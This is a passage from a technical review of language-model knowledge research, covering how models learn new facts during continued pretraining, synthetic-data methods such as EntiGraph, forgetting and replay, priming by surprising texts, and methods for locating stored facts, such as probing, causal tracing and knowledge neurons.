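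Kim and colleagues therefore changed the memory directly. In each layer of the final checkpoint, they took the half of the memory vectors with the smallest average coefficients and rescaled the corresponding rows of the first matrix to bring those coefficients to the layer's average, or to a chosen multiple of it. Raising the coefficients to the average or above generally led the model to learn more of the new facts and lose less of its general ability. A target of half the average made both results worse.

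The intervention supports the idea that wider use of the memory helps, but the altered model still learned less than an earlier checkpoint with similar knowledge entropy. Making the same change to early and middle checkpoints worsened their final results. The intervention also changes the model's output from the start, so its effects may not come from the wider spread of updates alone.

The results at different learning rates are a bigger problem for the theory. Kim and colleagues measured knowledge entropy before the new training, so each checkpoint has the same value in every row of the table. Yet at a learning rate of 0.0001, the final checkpoint learned slightly more than the earliest one. Low knowledge entropy is therefore not enough by itself to impair learning, although it may do so when updates are large.

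The measured decline is also small, less than 1 per cent in the 1B model. Because the formula averages over tokens first, it can give the same value for a model that uses many memory vectors for every token and one that uses a few vectors for each token but different ones each time.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

Part of the conflict disappears when the checkpoints are compared by training step. One OLMo step covers about 4.2 million tokens, so Chang and colleagues' latest checkpoint, at 1.5 trillion tokens, comes after about 358,000 steps, only halfway through the 1B model's pretraining. Their middle and latest checkpoints are close to Kim and colleagues' first and second. Between those two points, acquisition in Kim and colleagues' main setting barely changed, from 25.2 to 24.8 per cent. The clear decline came later, in a part of the 1B model's pretraining that Chang and colleagues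 did not test.

The difference in stage does not explain everything, because Chang and colleagues' late 7B checkpoint was nearly two-thirds of the way through pretraining, and Kim and colleagues report a decline for the 7B model too. Kim and colleagues also used a higher learning rate in their main setting, about twice the constant rate in Chang and colleagues' control experiment and four times the late 7B checkpoint's rate in normal pretraining. The 1B results at a learning rate of 0.0001 show that the decline can vanish when updates are smaller. Late checkpoints also seem sensitive to how training restarts. When Kim and colleagues used much larger batches, the final checkpoint's surprisal on the new facts nearly doubled, which they attribute to raising the learning rate too quickly at the start.

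The choice of data for continued pretraining may also matter. Chang and colleagues kept training on OLMo's own pretraining data, while Kim and colleagues switched to medical abstracts. When they used general web text instead, the gap in acquisition between early and late checkpoints shrank from 6.4 to 3.4 percentage points.

Finally, the two studies measure learning at different times. Effectivity measures the gain soon after an exposure, whereas Kim and colleagues' acquisition score also includes any forgetting before the end of the run. For passages that the final checkpoint saw only once, the answers were less probable after the run than before it. A late checkpoint could therefore gain as much from each exposure as an early one but score lower on acquisition because it forgets faster. Kim and colleagues' use of percentages does not explain the conflict, because all four checkpoints started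 with nearly the same surprisal on the new facts.

Zucchet and colleagues found that learning gets easier, but they studied an earlier period of training. They started with an untrained model and taught it one group of invented people after another. Each new group was easier to learn than the last until the learning rate had decayed so far that the parameters hardly changed. Changing groups too many times at a high learning rate reduced this advantage. They think later groups were probably easier because attention patterns formed on earlier groups also worked for them. OLMo had probably formed such patterns well before the end of its first 170 billion tokens, so Chang and colleagues would not have seen this improvement.

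Kim and colleagues also report that knowledge acquisition in OLMo rose early in pretraining, up to about 118,000 steps. Knowledge entropy was already falling during this period, so lower entropy does not accompany lower acquisition throughout pretraining.

The results are compatible with a model that first gets better at learning facts, then stays about the same, and finally gets worse if it trains on unfamiliar data with large updates. This pattern is inferred from experiments with different models and settings, and none of the three studies varied training stage, learning rate and type of data together. *LMEnt*, the suite for tracing knowledge from training data into models, could help test the pattern on real facts. Researchers would have to compare facts that appeared a similar number of times and at similar intervals, because otherwise a difference between early and late training could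 reflect how often the facts appeared.

### Writing text that links entities

Teaching a model a small set of documents poses a further problem, because most facts in them appear only once or twice. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, tried to solve this by having a language model write a much larger body of text from 265 articles and short books totalling 1.3 million tokens. They tested whether models could answer 4,609 multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark, without access to the documents during the test.

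In the EntiGraph method, GPT-4 first lists the important entities in a document, including people, places and concepts. A program then selects pairs and triples of these entities, and GPT-4 writes a text about how each pair or triple is related according to the document. A document with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, so the method can produce many texts with different subjects from the same source.

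Suppose a document states on one page that Ana Ruiz works for a certain firm, and on another that the firm has its headquarters in Quito. A paraphrase of the document usually keeps these facts on separate pages, but a text about Ana Ruiz and Quito has to connect them by stating that her employer has its headquarters there.

Llama 3 8B answered 39.5 per cent of the questions correctly before continued pretraining. Training on the original documents lowered its accuracy, while training on 455 million tokens of EntiGraph text raised it to 56.2 per cent. The accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of EntiGraph tokens. Repeated paraphrases of the documents gave diminishing returns, and Yang and colleagues stopped at 38 million tokens because EntiGraph was already clearly ahead. They attribute the weaker results to a lack of diversity, since a paraphrase changes a document's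 wording but keeps the same selection of facts and connections.

The result is consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that paraphrases make facts much easier to extract. They tested single attributes that every biography stated, whereas questions about a long story may depend on connections that the text never states.

### Knowledge as a matrix of relations

EntiGraph adds no new information to the documents, so Yang and colleagues built a mathematical model to explain how it can still help. They represent a language model's knowledge as a table with one row and one column for each of V entities. A cell contains 1 if the language model has learned how the row's entity relates to the column's entity, and 0 otherwise. Training on the source documents puts a 1 only in the cells for relations that the documents state.

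Each round of synthetic text then works as follows:

1. Pick two entities, x and y, at random.
2. Look for a chain of stated relations that leads from x to y.
3. If there is one, fill the cells that link x to every entity along the chain, including y. If there is none, change nothing.

The process can fill a cell only if such a chain connects its pair of entities. If each entity has λ stated relations on average, placed at random, the share of pairs connected by a chain approaches (1 − ρ)² as the table grows, where ρ is the smallest solution of ρ = e^(λ(ρ − 1)). With 1,000 entities and λ = 2, the documents state about 0.2 per cent of all possible relations, but chains connect about 63 per cent of the pairs.

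Some cells fill much sooner than others. If the chains from x to k different entities pass through or end at y, any of those k choices will fill the cell for x and y. The chance of this in one round is k / (V(V − 1)), so the chance that the cell is still empty after t rounds is

(1 − k / (V(V − 1)))ᵗ

With 1,000 entities, a cell with k = 100 takes about 10,000 rounds to fill on average, and one with k = 1 takes about a million. Each cell follows an exponential curve with its own speed, and accuracy is the average over all cells:

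accuracy after t rounds ≈ p + C · (1 − Σ μ(k) · (1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

Here p is the share of relations stated in the documents, C is the share that the process can add, μ(k) is the proportion of cells of type k, and aₖ is the chance that such a cell is filled in one round. This mixture of exponentials rises linearly at first, then roughly with the logarithm of the amount of text, and then levels off.

The formula closely matches the measured accuracy up to 455 million tokens, but this is only a modest test, because Yang and colleagues fitted it to the same results and many smooth curves would fit a logarithmic rise. The model also assumes that stating a relation once stores it permanently, whereas Chang and colleagues found that gains build up over several exposures and fade between them. It also implies that paraphrases are useless, since they only restate relations whose cells are already full. The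 model therefore explains the advantage of new connections but not the benefits of repetition and varied wording.

### Mixing questions with documents

In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared four such methods: EntiGraph; paraphrasing; Active Reading, in which a language model first devises strategies for rewriting a document; and synthetic questions with explained answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on up to 700 million tokens of text written by Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters. With every method, accuracy on QuALITY levelled off below that of retrieval, in which a program finds relevant passages and puts them in the original model's prompt.

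At 88 million tokens, using the stronger 70B model to write the training text improved results by 4.5 per cent on average for document methods, but by only 0.1 per cent for questions. Han and colleagues suspected that documents mainly supply facts, while questions also teach the model to recall and use them. Training on equal amounts of questions and Active Reading documents raised accuracy to 67.0 per cent, compared with 65.3 per cent for retrieval. Mixing different kinds of documents hardly helped.

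To check this explanation, they combined documents about the QuALITY stories with questions about medical records. The model did better than with the story documents alone, although the medical questions contained no facts about the stories. Questions about the stories helped even more, so these seem to provide facts as well as practice. The gain from medical questions fits Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier result that including questions about some people in pretraining made facts about other people easier to extract.

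A further change, Focal Rewriting, gives the writer a specific question to focus on for each document, so that the rewrites cover different topics. Accuracy on QuALITY then reached 68.2 per cent. The table compares this final method with retrieval on three sets of documents, using two 8-billion-parameter models.

| Documents | Model | Retrieval only | New training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
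| QuALITY (stories and articles) | Llama 3.1 | 65.3% | 68.2% | 69.7% |
| QuALITY (stories and articles) | Qwen3 | 69.2% | 70.1% | 73.6% |
| LongHealth (medical records) | Llama 3.1 | 70.0% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
| LongHealth (medical records) | Qwen3 | 73.7% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
| FinanceBench (company reports) | Llama 3.1 | 48.0% | 52.6% | 54.3% |
| FinanceBench (company reports) | Qwen3 | 58.8% | 55.5% | 60.2% |

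The trained models beat retrieval in five of six cases, but they may not have stored most of the documents. The model used for retrieval was not trained on the synthetic questions, and the experiment with medical questions shows that such training can help by itself. On QuALITY and LongHealth, the model could also reach the right option by eliminating others, so accuracy there measures factual memorisation less directly than attribute loss does in the biography experiments.

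Larger models again needed less text. Han and colleagues estimate that Qwen3 14B would need 102 synthetic tokens for every source token to match retrieval on QuALITY, while the 1.7B model would need 813. They trained these models on at most 88 million tokens, about 50 times the size of the sources. Both estimates therefore depend on the logarithmic trend continuing, and Yang and colleagues' mathematical model predicts that the trend eventually stops.

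## What happens to old facts when new ones are trained in?

Training a model on new documents can damage its recall of facts it learned earlier. Zucchet and colleagues measured this by taking a model that already recalled facts about one group of people well and training it on facts about new people. The model lost much of what it had stored about the first group before it learned much about the second.

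### A collapse within a few hundred steps

The researchers took their standard model, which had been trained on biographies of 64,000 people, and trained it further on biographies of 1,000 to 16,000 new people. They call this fine-tuning, but it is a form of continued pretraining. They used a learning rate less than a tenth of the highest rate in the original training.

Recall of facts about the original people still collapsed within the first few hundred steps, and adding more new people made the collapse worse. The model learned the new biographies only after much longer training. Lack of capacity can't explain the collapse, because the attributes of all 80,000 people in the largest test come to about 4.7 million bits, and a model with 44 million parameters could hold roughly 88 million bits at 2 bits per parameter.

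The attribute loss for the original people rose almost to the no-knowledge baseline, but the model's accuracy on them stayed above zero. A loss near the baseline doesn't show that the model had lost everything, because confident errors also raise the loss. With the figures from the earlier example of 300 universities, a model could have a loss at the baseline while being confident and right about 29 per cent of people and confident and wrong about the rest.

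Training on only part of the population did not cause a collapse if the model had seen those people before. Zucchet and colleagues trained another model on 128,000 people, 8,000 of whom appeared more often than the rest. It recalled about half of the attributes of the less frequent people. Further training on these people alone raised that figure to nearly 70 per cent with no sudden drop in performance, so the damage seems to come from unfamiliar names.

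Zucchet and colleagues tested replay, which mixes earlier training data into the new data, by training the model on 4,000 new people and varying how often the original people appeared alongside them. Going by their settings, replay made up between a third and 97 per cent of the biographies. Replay reduced the final loss of old facts and helped the model recover them, but did not prevent the initial drop.

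The model also recovered some old facts without replay of the old biographies. In runs that switched to a new group of people at regular intervals, it forgot faster than it learned. But when the learning rate was low, its recall of an earlier group sometimes improved after the first drop.

In *Retentive or Forgetful?*, Cao, Tang and colleagues (2023) saw similar recoveries with real facts. They trained BERT and GPT-2 on 23 Wikidata relations, one at a time, and repeated the cycle many times. Recall of one relation sometimes collapsed after the model was trained on another relation with few possible answers, such as the continent a place belongs to, and returned once the model moved on to a different relation. Facts that return this way must have survived in some form, so testing a model just after its training data changes can overstate the lasting damage.

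In these experiments, models with random starting parameters forgot each relation as soon as training on the next one began, however often the cycle repeated. Pretrained models also forgot at first, but they kept more after each cycle and eventually retained all the relations. Cao and colleagues also found that closely related facts interfered more with each other. Recall of countries' official languages suffered more from training on people's native languages than from training on record labels. However, each relation returned once per cycle, which is a form of replay. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, the original people's biographies returned only when the researchers added them to the later training data.

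### Tracing the damage to MLP memories

The collapse could have two causes inside the network. Training on new people might disrupt the attention patterns that carry information from a name to the answer, leaving the stored facts intact but impossible for the model to retrieve. Or it might overwrite the associations stored in the MLP layers.

During a training run with 4,000 new people, Zucchet and colleagues measured how strongly the last token of a name attends to the rest of the name, and how strongly the model attends to the name when it predicts an attribute. Both stayed stable while recall fell.

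They then tried to reproduce the collapse in a network without attention, a single MLP with 256 hidden units. It learns to match each key, which stands for a name, with one of 30 values, which stand for attributes. Each key is a random vector of 64 numbers. They trained the network on 8,192 pairs, then on new pairs with or without replay. Much like the language model, it lost old pairs quickly and learned new ones more slowly, and replay partly helped.

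An even simpler memory shows how such interference can arise. Suppose that one matrix W turns each key k into an output Wk. To correct an error e on a new key, training adds a multiple of e·kᵀ to the matrix, which also changes the output for every old key:

change for old key = η · (k_new · k_old) · e

Here η is the learning rate. The old output stays the same only if the two keys are at right angles. For random 64-dimensional keys of length 1, the dot product typically has a magnitude of about 1/8, so each correction also changes the old outputs slightly. The errors are largest at the start of the new training, partly because the model makes confident wrong guesses about unfamiliar people.

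The small network shows that an MLP can produce this collapse on its own, but MLP layers may not account for all of the damage in the language model. The attention layers could have changed in other ways even though their attention patterns stayed stable, because each head has separate parameters that determine what information it copies. A more direct test would be to restore only the MLP parameters to their values from before the new training and check whether recall returns.

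### Why replay and regularisation act differently

*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* offers a mathematical account of the forgetting. Its model has one attention layer, and every token in the prompt contributes to the score of each possible answer:

score of answer o = Σ z(s) · y(o, s)

The sum runs over the tokens s, where z(s) is the attention on token s and y(o, s) is how strongly that token supports answer o. The table of y values stores the facts. The researchers assume that this table is learned much faster than attention, so they treat attention as fixed. Zucchet and colleagues' measurements make that assumption plausible.

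Training moves each token's values towards a target, which depends on how often the token appears with each answer in the current training data. Reduced to a single number, the result is approximately

gap after T steps ≈ (1 − c)ᵀ · initial gap + fluctuations

where c depends on the learning rate, the attention on the token and the shape of the loss. The influence of the starting point fades exponentially. If continued pretraining uses only new data, the old associations of every token in that data eventually disappear. Recall of Ana Ruiz's birth city could suffer because the model reads about other people called Ana, who were born elsewhere. A token that never appears in the new data keeps its values, but templates and common names appear in both sets.

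Regularisation tries to prevent this by adding a penalty to the loss when parameters move away from their old values:

total loss = loss on new data + (k/2) · Σ ωᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the old value of parameter θᵢ, ωᵢ is its estimated importance and k sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers conclude that the penalty slows forgetting without changing the solution that training eventually reaches. In their test of elastic weight consolidation, a common method of this type, the model forgot more slowly at first but retained no more in the end. Too strong a penalty could make the result worse.

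Their conclusion is an approximation, as a case with one parameter shows. If the new data pulls the parameter towards θ_new with strength h, the total loss is lowest at

θ = (h · θ_new + kω · θ*) / (h + kω)

When ω is close to zero, the parameter still ends up near θ_new, and the penalty only slows its movement there. When ω is large, the penalty changes where the parameter ends up, but it also makes the new fact harder to learn. The researchers argue that a token's old associations survive only if all its values count as important, which they do not expect when a model stores many facts.

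Replay changes the target instead of slowing the approach to it. If α is the share of new data,

target for a token = (1 − α) · old answers + α · new answers

Suppose 10 per cent of the original people called Ana studied law, compared with 2 per cent of the new ones. Training only on new people moves the model's association between Ana and law towards 2 per cent. If a fifth of the training data is replayed from the original people, the association moves towards 3.6 per cent instead, and longer training does not remove the old contribution. Coverage also matters. Replaying one biography of every original person led to less forgetting than replaying two biographies of half of them, although the amount of text was about the same.

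The theory leaves out the step in which a real transformer combines the pieces of a name. In the theory's model, "Ana" and "Ruiz" support answers separately, so there is no single representation of Ana Ruiz, and there is no MLP layer to store facts about her. The researchers say they can't yet explain how tokens combine into concepts. Their account of replay is therefore more useful for predicting the direction of its effect than for predicting how much a full-sized model will forget.

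### Letting the model write its own replay data

Developers who continue training someone else's model often lack the original data. They can have the pretrained model write replay text, but they need prompts that bring out the facts most at risk. The theory suggests that these facts are attached to tokens that also appear in the new data. The researchers built a method called STOC (Selecting Tokens via attentiOn Contribution) on this idea:

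1. Run each new passage through the model and average the attention scores of its tokens over all layers and heads.
2. Use these scores to select short snippets, which should contain the most specific information.
3. Prompt the pretrained model with the snippets and collect its continuations.
4. Remove near-duplicates if necessary and mix the remaining text into the new data.

The experiment tested STOC on a 160-million-parameter Pythia model with 100,000 original people and 20,000 new ones. It compared STOC with replay text from randomly chosen snippets and with LAMOL, an older method that uses special tokens as prompts. The table gives the percentage of attributes that the model reproduced exactly.

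| Replay method | Share of replay | Old facts, all layers trained | New facts, all layers trained | Old facts, first six layers frozen | New facts, first six layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random snippets | 50% | 3.1 | 72.6 | 6.9 | 70.5 |
| LAMOL | 50% | 6.0 | 85.3 | 9.3 | 82.5 |
| STOC | 50% | 29.8 | 71.4 | 33.9 | 70.7 |
| Random snippets | 10% | 0.9 | 72.0 | 3.9 | 73.2 |
| LAMOL | 10% | 3.0 | 79.8 | 7.6 | 75.0 |
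| STOC | 10% | 7.2 | 77.4 | 21.6 | 74.9 |

STOC retained far more old facts than the other methods, and freezing the first six layers helped further. But a Pythia model of this size had reached about 81 per cent after its original training, so even the best result in the table is less than half of that. With equal shares of old and new text, STOC also learned fewer new facts than LAMOL. The researchers state that 10 per cent replay preserves a substantial amount of old knowledge, but these results support that claim only weakly when the model itself writes the replayed text.

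They also continued training two models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, on a billion tokens of legal text. Without replay, accuracy on the non-law questions of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, was 22 to 24 per cent, no better than guessing among four options. STOC raised it to 40 per cent for the smaller model and 42 per cent for the larger one, and LAMOL raised it to about 39 per cent for both. Replay therefore made a large difference, but the choice of replay prompt mattered much less than it did for biographies.

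### Lower loss without better recall

Real documents also revise facts, which the standard biographies never do. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, studied this with Wikipedia pages about 100 people and places, half of them mentioned often in OLMo's pretraining data and half less often. For each subject, they replaced the main page and up to 99 supporting pages with the January 2025 versions. The resulting 9,171 documents had a familiar style but updated content.

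They trained OLMo 7B and two Llama models on these pages for ten epochs using LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices. All three models had already been instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow requests. After each epoch, the researchers asked the models ten questions about each subject and scored recall by the share of words in the right answer that appeared in the model's reply. They also tested general ability with MMLU and with SocialIQA, which contains questions about social situations.

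The table shows the results for plain LoRA. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token in bits, so lower values mean better predictions.

| Model and measure | Before | Epoch 2 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 6 | Epoch 8 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B, perplexity | – | 8.28 | 8.05 | 7.89 | 7.76 | 7.65 |
| OLMo 7B, factual recall | 41% | 45% | 41% | 39% | 38% | 35% |
| OLMo 7B, general tests | 64% | 54% | 56% | 56% | 55% | 56% |
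| Llama 8B, perplexity | – | 7.16 | 6.54 | 6.12 | 5.80 | 5.56 |
| Llama 8B, factual recall | 52% | 52% | 48% | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| Llama 8B, general tests | 72% | 54% | 53% | 50% | 46% | 44% |
| Llama 1B, perplexity | – | 11.66 | 11.06 | 10.73 | 10.49 | 10.30 |
| Llama 1B, factual recall | 30% | 35% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Llama 1B, general tests | 50% | 36% | 27% | 31% | 28% | 26% |

Perplexity fell steadily in every model, but only in OLMo did recall clearly rise and then fall. Recall did not improve overall in the larger Llama, while in the smaller one it improved and then stayed level. The models also kept gaining and losing recall of individual subjects, which the averages do not show. In Llama 1B, the internal connections that mattered most for recall changed sharply after the first epoch.

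Perplexity averages over every token on a page, and most tokens do not state the answer to any test question. A model can therefore lower its perplexity by predicting names, phrases and page layouts better, without storing the facts. Attribute loss in the biography experiments avoids this problem because it is measured only on the tokens that state the facts.

More training did not help. When Mousavi and colleagues trained Llama 1B for 100 epochs on just the 100 main pages, recall rose from 30 per cent to a peak of about 38 per cent within the first five epochs, then dropped to between 20 and 23 per cent. Meanwhile, perplexity fell and levelled off.

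They also tried penalising changes in the model's predictions. A penalty for departing from the original model's predictions kept OLMo's general scores almost intact for all ten epochs, but recall rose by no more than about 2 points. A weaker penalty for departing from the previous epoch's predictions let recall reach 49 per cent before it fell to 42. The stronger penalty protected old abilities by blocking most of the new learning, as the one-parameter example predicts for large ω.

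The documents did contain the answers. With the right page in its prompt, OLMo scored 64 per cent on frequent subjects and 61 per cent on rare ones, compared with 56 and 42 per cent at its best point in training. A score of 100 per cent is therefore not a realistic ceiling for this measure.

In Llama 1B, average recall after four epochs had risen by 10 points for subjects that were rare in pretraining and 11 points for frequent ones. Mousavi and colleagues describe a subject's frequency in pretraining as the strongest predictor of learning, and rare subjects seldom reached their threshold of 60 per cent recall. But rare subjects also started lower, so the threshold makes the difference in learning look much larger than it was in this model.

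The experiment is limited evidence about forgetting in general. LoRA changed only the query and value matrices in the attention layers and left the MLP parameters frozen. Zucchet and colleagues explain the collapse they observed by the overwriting of MLP parameters, but that can't have caused the instability here. Full training might behave differently. The questions also cover each whole page, including facts that had not changed since pretraining, so the recall score mixes new learning with the loss of old knowledge.

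Some of the decline may also come from a loss of instruction-following. The researchers trained on plain text but tested with questions and instructions. After ten epochs, Llama 1B scored 27 per cent on SocialIQA, below the 33 per cent expected from guessing among three options. A model that no longer answers in the requested form could score this low even if it still knows the answers.

### Surprising texts spread further

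A new fact can also affect unrelated answers. In *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a text that linked joy with the colour vermilion. Afterwards, the model also described sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion.

They measured this effect with 1,320 short texts. Each contains one of 12 keywords from four themes: colours, places, jobs and foods. The texts range from plain true statements to words in random order. In a separate run for each text, the researchers inserted it into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of ordinary training data. They then used prompts on the same theme, such as an unfinished sentence about the colour of sand, to calculate a priming score:

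priming score = average of (keyword probability after training / keyword probability before)

A score of 1 means no change on average. The score measures how far a keyword spreads, but it doesn't directly measure how many old facts the model has lost, because a word can become 100 times as probable and still be an unlikely answer.

The keyword's probability in its own text before training predicted the score better than any other property that Sun and colleagues measured beforehand. Keywords with a probability below about 1 in 1,000 (10 bits of surprisal) tended to spread to other prompts, while more probable keywords hardly did. The relationship held in PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models, and within each group of 110 texts that shared a keyword. Texts in the same group have the same test prompts and starting probabilities on those prompts, so the pattern does not arise just because rare words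 have more room to rise in probability.

Sun and colleagues found that surprisal before training predicted later interference more reliably than entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty. The two measures can differ, since "vermilion" can have the same surprisal whether the model spreads its probability across many colours or puts most of it on yellow.

Surprise might help explain the collapse in the biography experiments. In the example with 300 universities, the model with no knowledge gives the right answer a probability of 0.0033, which is above the threshold, while the confidently wrong model gives it 0.00033, which is below. Overconfidence about new people could therefore make their facts more likely to wrongly appear in answers about other people. Sun and colleagues measured the threshold on other kinds of text, so it may not apply to biographies.

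One experiment tested whether surprise causes the spread by rewriting the 48 texts with the highest priming scores. The new versions introduced each odd claim through intermediate steps, which made the keyword less surprising. Priming fell by a median of 75 per cent in PaLM-2 and 50 per cent in Gemma and Llama, while the models still learned the original texts. The rewriting also changed the texts' length and content, so surprise may not account for the whole reduction.

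Another remedy discarded the largest 8 per cent of the parameter updates and left the texts unchanged. In PaLM-2 this cut priming by a median of 96 per cent, with little effect on how well the model learned the text or predicted Wikipedia. Sun and colleagues can't yet explain why it works. They had expected texts that required more learning to cause more priming, but learning and priming rose together over the first five training steps only in PaLM-2, not in Gemma or Llama.

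## How do researchers find where a fact is stored?

To tell whether new training has overwritten an old fact, researchers first need to know which part of the network held it. They mostly use four methods. Researchers use probing to test whether an attribute can be read from the network's internal vectors, without changing the computation. Causal tracing, knowledge neurons and edge attribution all measure or estimate how the answer changes when part of the computation changes. Because these methods examine different things, they can give different locations for the same fact.

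### Probing

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict an attribute from hidden states (the residual-stream vectors after each layer) while the model's own parameters stay frozen. For Ana Ruiz's birth city, a linear probe gives each city c a score

score(c) = w_c · h + b_c

where h is the hidden state and training sets the weights w_c and b_c. The probe predicts the city with the highest score.

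Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to explain why varied wording made facts easier to extract. They ran each pretrained model on its biographies and trained linear classifiers on the last layer's hidden states at six positions, each just before an attribute first appeared. They also trained a very small adjustment to the token embeddings to adapt the model to the new task. If a model connects the employer to the name, a probe should predict the employer correctly before the biography states any attribute. The table gives the probe's accuracy at that point for the first token of two attributes.

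| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Birth city | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| One, standard order | 5.9% | about 2% |
| Five, each in new wording, standard order | 44.6% | 5.5% |
| Five, same sentences in different orders | 58.0% | 97.0% |
| Five, in new wording and different orders | 100% | 99.9% |
| Always guessing the most common answer | 2.5% | 1.5% |

With one fixed biography, the probe found the employer only at the position directly before it, where accuracy jumped from 2.4 to 99.5 per cent. The model had evidently tied the employer to the preceding facts, as its failure on the questions had suggested. When the wording and order varied, the probe could already find the employer at the person's name.

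A second probe received only the person's full name. Across the different versions of the data, its accuracy closely followed the model's accuracy on questions after fine-tuning. In another dataset, Allen-Zhu and Li shuffled the sentences in pairs, so that the university always came before the major but the pair could appear anywhere. The first probe predicted the major much better once the biography had stated the university. Models can therefore attach a fact to a neighbouring fact even when much of the sentence order varies.

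A successful probe shows that a linear function can extract the attribute from a hidden state, but not whether the model uses this information to answer or which parameters supplied it. The probe could also learn the facts during its own training. But in this experiment the same kind of probe scored about 2 per cent on one model and 99.9 per cent on another, so the difference must come mainly from the models.

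### Causal tracing

To find out which hidden states affect the answer, a researcher has to change them. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a procedure with three runs of the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researcher saves every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, so that the model can no longer tell whom the prompt is about. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings.
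3. In the restored run, the name is again noisy, but the researcher replaces one hidden state with its value from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.

For a right answer o, the effects are

total effect = p_clean(o) − p_corrupted(o)

indirect effect = p_restored(o) − p_corrupted(o)

Attention patching is a similar transplant, but between two models.

Suppose a 12-layer model gives "Lima" a probability of 0.90 after "Ana Ruiz was born in the city of", and 0.02 when the name is noisy. The total effect is 0.88. The researcher now restores one state at a time, with these made-up results:

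| Restored state | p(Lima) | Indirect effect | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ana", layer 6 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 2% |
| "iz", layer 6 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 50% |
| "born", layer 6 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0% |
| "of", layer 6 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1% |
| "of", layer 12 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 100% |

The last row would be the same for any fact, because the model computes its answer from that state alone. The result at "iz", the end of the name, is more interesting. By layer 6, the state at "iz" contains enough information about Ana Ruiz to restore half of the lost probability, even though all the other states still come from the noisy run. The researcher can then restore only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs at this position to see which contributed more.

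Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). Corrupting the subject in the prompt lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. When they held the MLP outputs at the last subject token at their corrupted values, restoring states in the lowest layers had no effect, so the information in those states must pass through later MLP layers to affect the answer.

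A large indirect effect shows that information needed for the answer passes through the restored state. The state at layer 6 contains everything the first six layers added, so its effect does not identify which layer's parameters hold the fact. Recovery of the answer shows that the restored state can support recall, but the network may have another route that works without it.

### Knowledge neurons

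A neuron in an MLP layer is one unit between its two matrices, and its activation determines how strongly one memory vector contributes to the output. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons that express particular facts in BERT. Let p(w) be the probability of the right answer when the researcher sets a neuron's activation to w, and let w̄ be its normal activation. The neuron's score is

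score = w̄ · ∫₀¹ p′(αw̄) dα

where p′ is the slope of p. The formula adds up the changes in probability as the activation rises from zero to its normal value. For one neuron changed by itself, the exact integral equals p(w̄) − p(0), which is the probability lost by switching the neuron off. Dai and colleagues approximated it with 20 steps.

A high-scoring neuron might respond to the grammar of a prompt instead of the fact. The researchers therefore scored neurons on several differently worded prompts for each fact and kept those that scored highly on most of them, with the threshold initially set at 70 per cent. This left an average of 4.1 neurons per fact. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.2 neurons on average, while facts with different relations shared almost none.

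Switching off a fact's neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. The first result is partly circular, because researchers used the score to select neurons whose removal should lower the probability. A test on web text provides more independent evidence. The neurons' average activation was 0.49 on passages with both the subject and the answer, which was masked, and 0.02 on passages with only the subject.

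Dai and colleagues adjusted the filter for each relation until it left between two and five neurons on average, so the small number partly reflects their choice. With those neurons switched off, the model still gave the correct answer about 71 per cent of its original probability. These results therefore do not show that a fact occupies four neurons.

Most of the neurons Dai and colleagues identified were in BERT's top layers, whereas Meng and colleagues found the strongest MLP effects in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL. The findings are compatible because Dai and colleagues examined only the position of the missing answer, while the early site in causal tracing is at the subject's name.

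### Edge attribution and circuits

Circuit researchers study how a model's components work together, which a list of important neurons or layers does not show. They treat the model as a graph, with attention heads and MLP layers as nodes and the connections between them as edges. They then look for a circuit, a small part of the graph that can do a task nearly as well as the whole model. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so testing each one separately takes a lot of computation.

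Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from two matched prompts, such as "Tirana, the capital of" (the clean prompt) and "Brasilia, the capital of". The metric might be the logit of "Albania" minus that of "Brazil", and the loss is the negative of this metric. For an edge from node u to node v, EAP multiplies the difference between u's outputs on the two prompts by the slope of the loss with respect to v's input. EAP measures this slope only on the clean prompt, which causes errors when the loss is flat there.

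Suppose an edge carries a single number, which is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The metric rises from 0 to 1 as this number increases from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 1. The slope is zero at the clean value, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero, although corrupting the edge would reduce the metric from 1 to 0. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) warns that such errors can produce broken circuits with missing intermediate nodes.

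Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, corrected this by averaging the slope over several blends of the two prompts. Their method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), gives each edge the score

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′)) / ∂zᵥ

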